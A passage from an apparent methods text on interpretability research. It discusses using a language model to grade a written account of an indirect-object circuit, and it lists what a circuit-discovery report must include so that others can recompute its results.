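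Lan and colleagues had a language model grade a written account of an indirect-object circuit against ten criteria. It found evidence for eight, and none that the result held for other random seeds or other ways of breaking ties. A check like this finds omissions cheaply, but it can't find a bad score that the account reports in full. In the imagined medical audit, the fault appeared only when the auditors recomputed the results. A report therefore has to contain enough for someone else to do that:

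- the exact claim, and whether it concerns the whole model or the circuit run alone
- the version of the model, the components, and the alignment map
- the distributions of inputs and interventions, including what replaces an ablated activation
- the rule for when two outputs count as the same
- the error limits, δ, the number of runs and the rule for stopping
- how the researcher found the circuit, including the data, the number of candidates, the tie-breaking rule, and how much repeated searches overlap compared with chance
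- the controls that should have failed, and whether they did
- the number of mismatches in every part and every attempt, including the failed ones
- the code, prompts and random seeds
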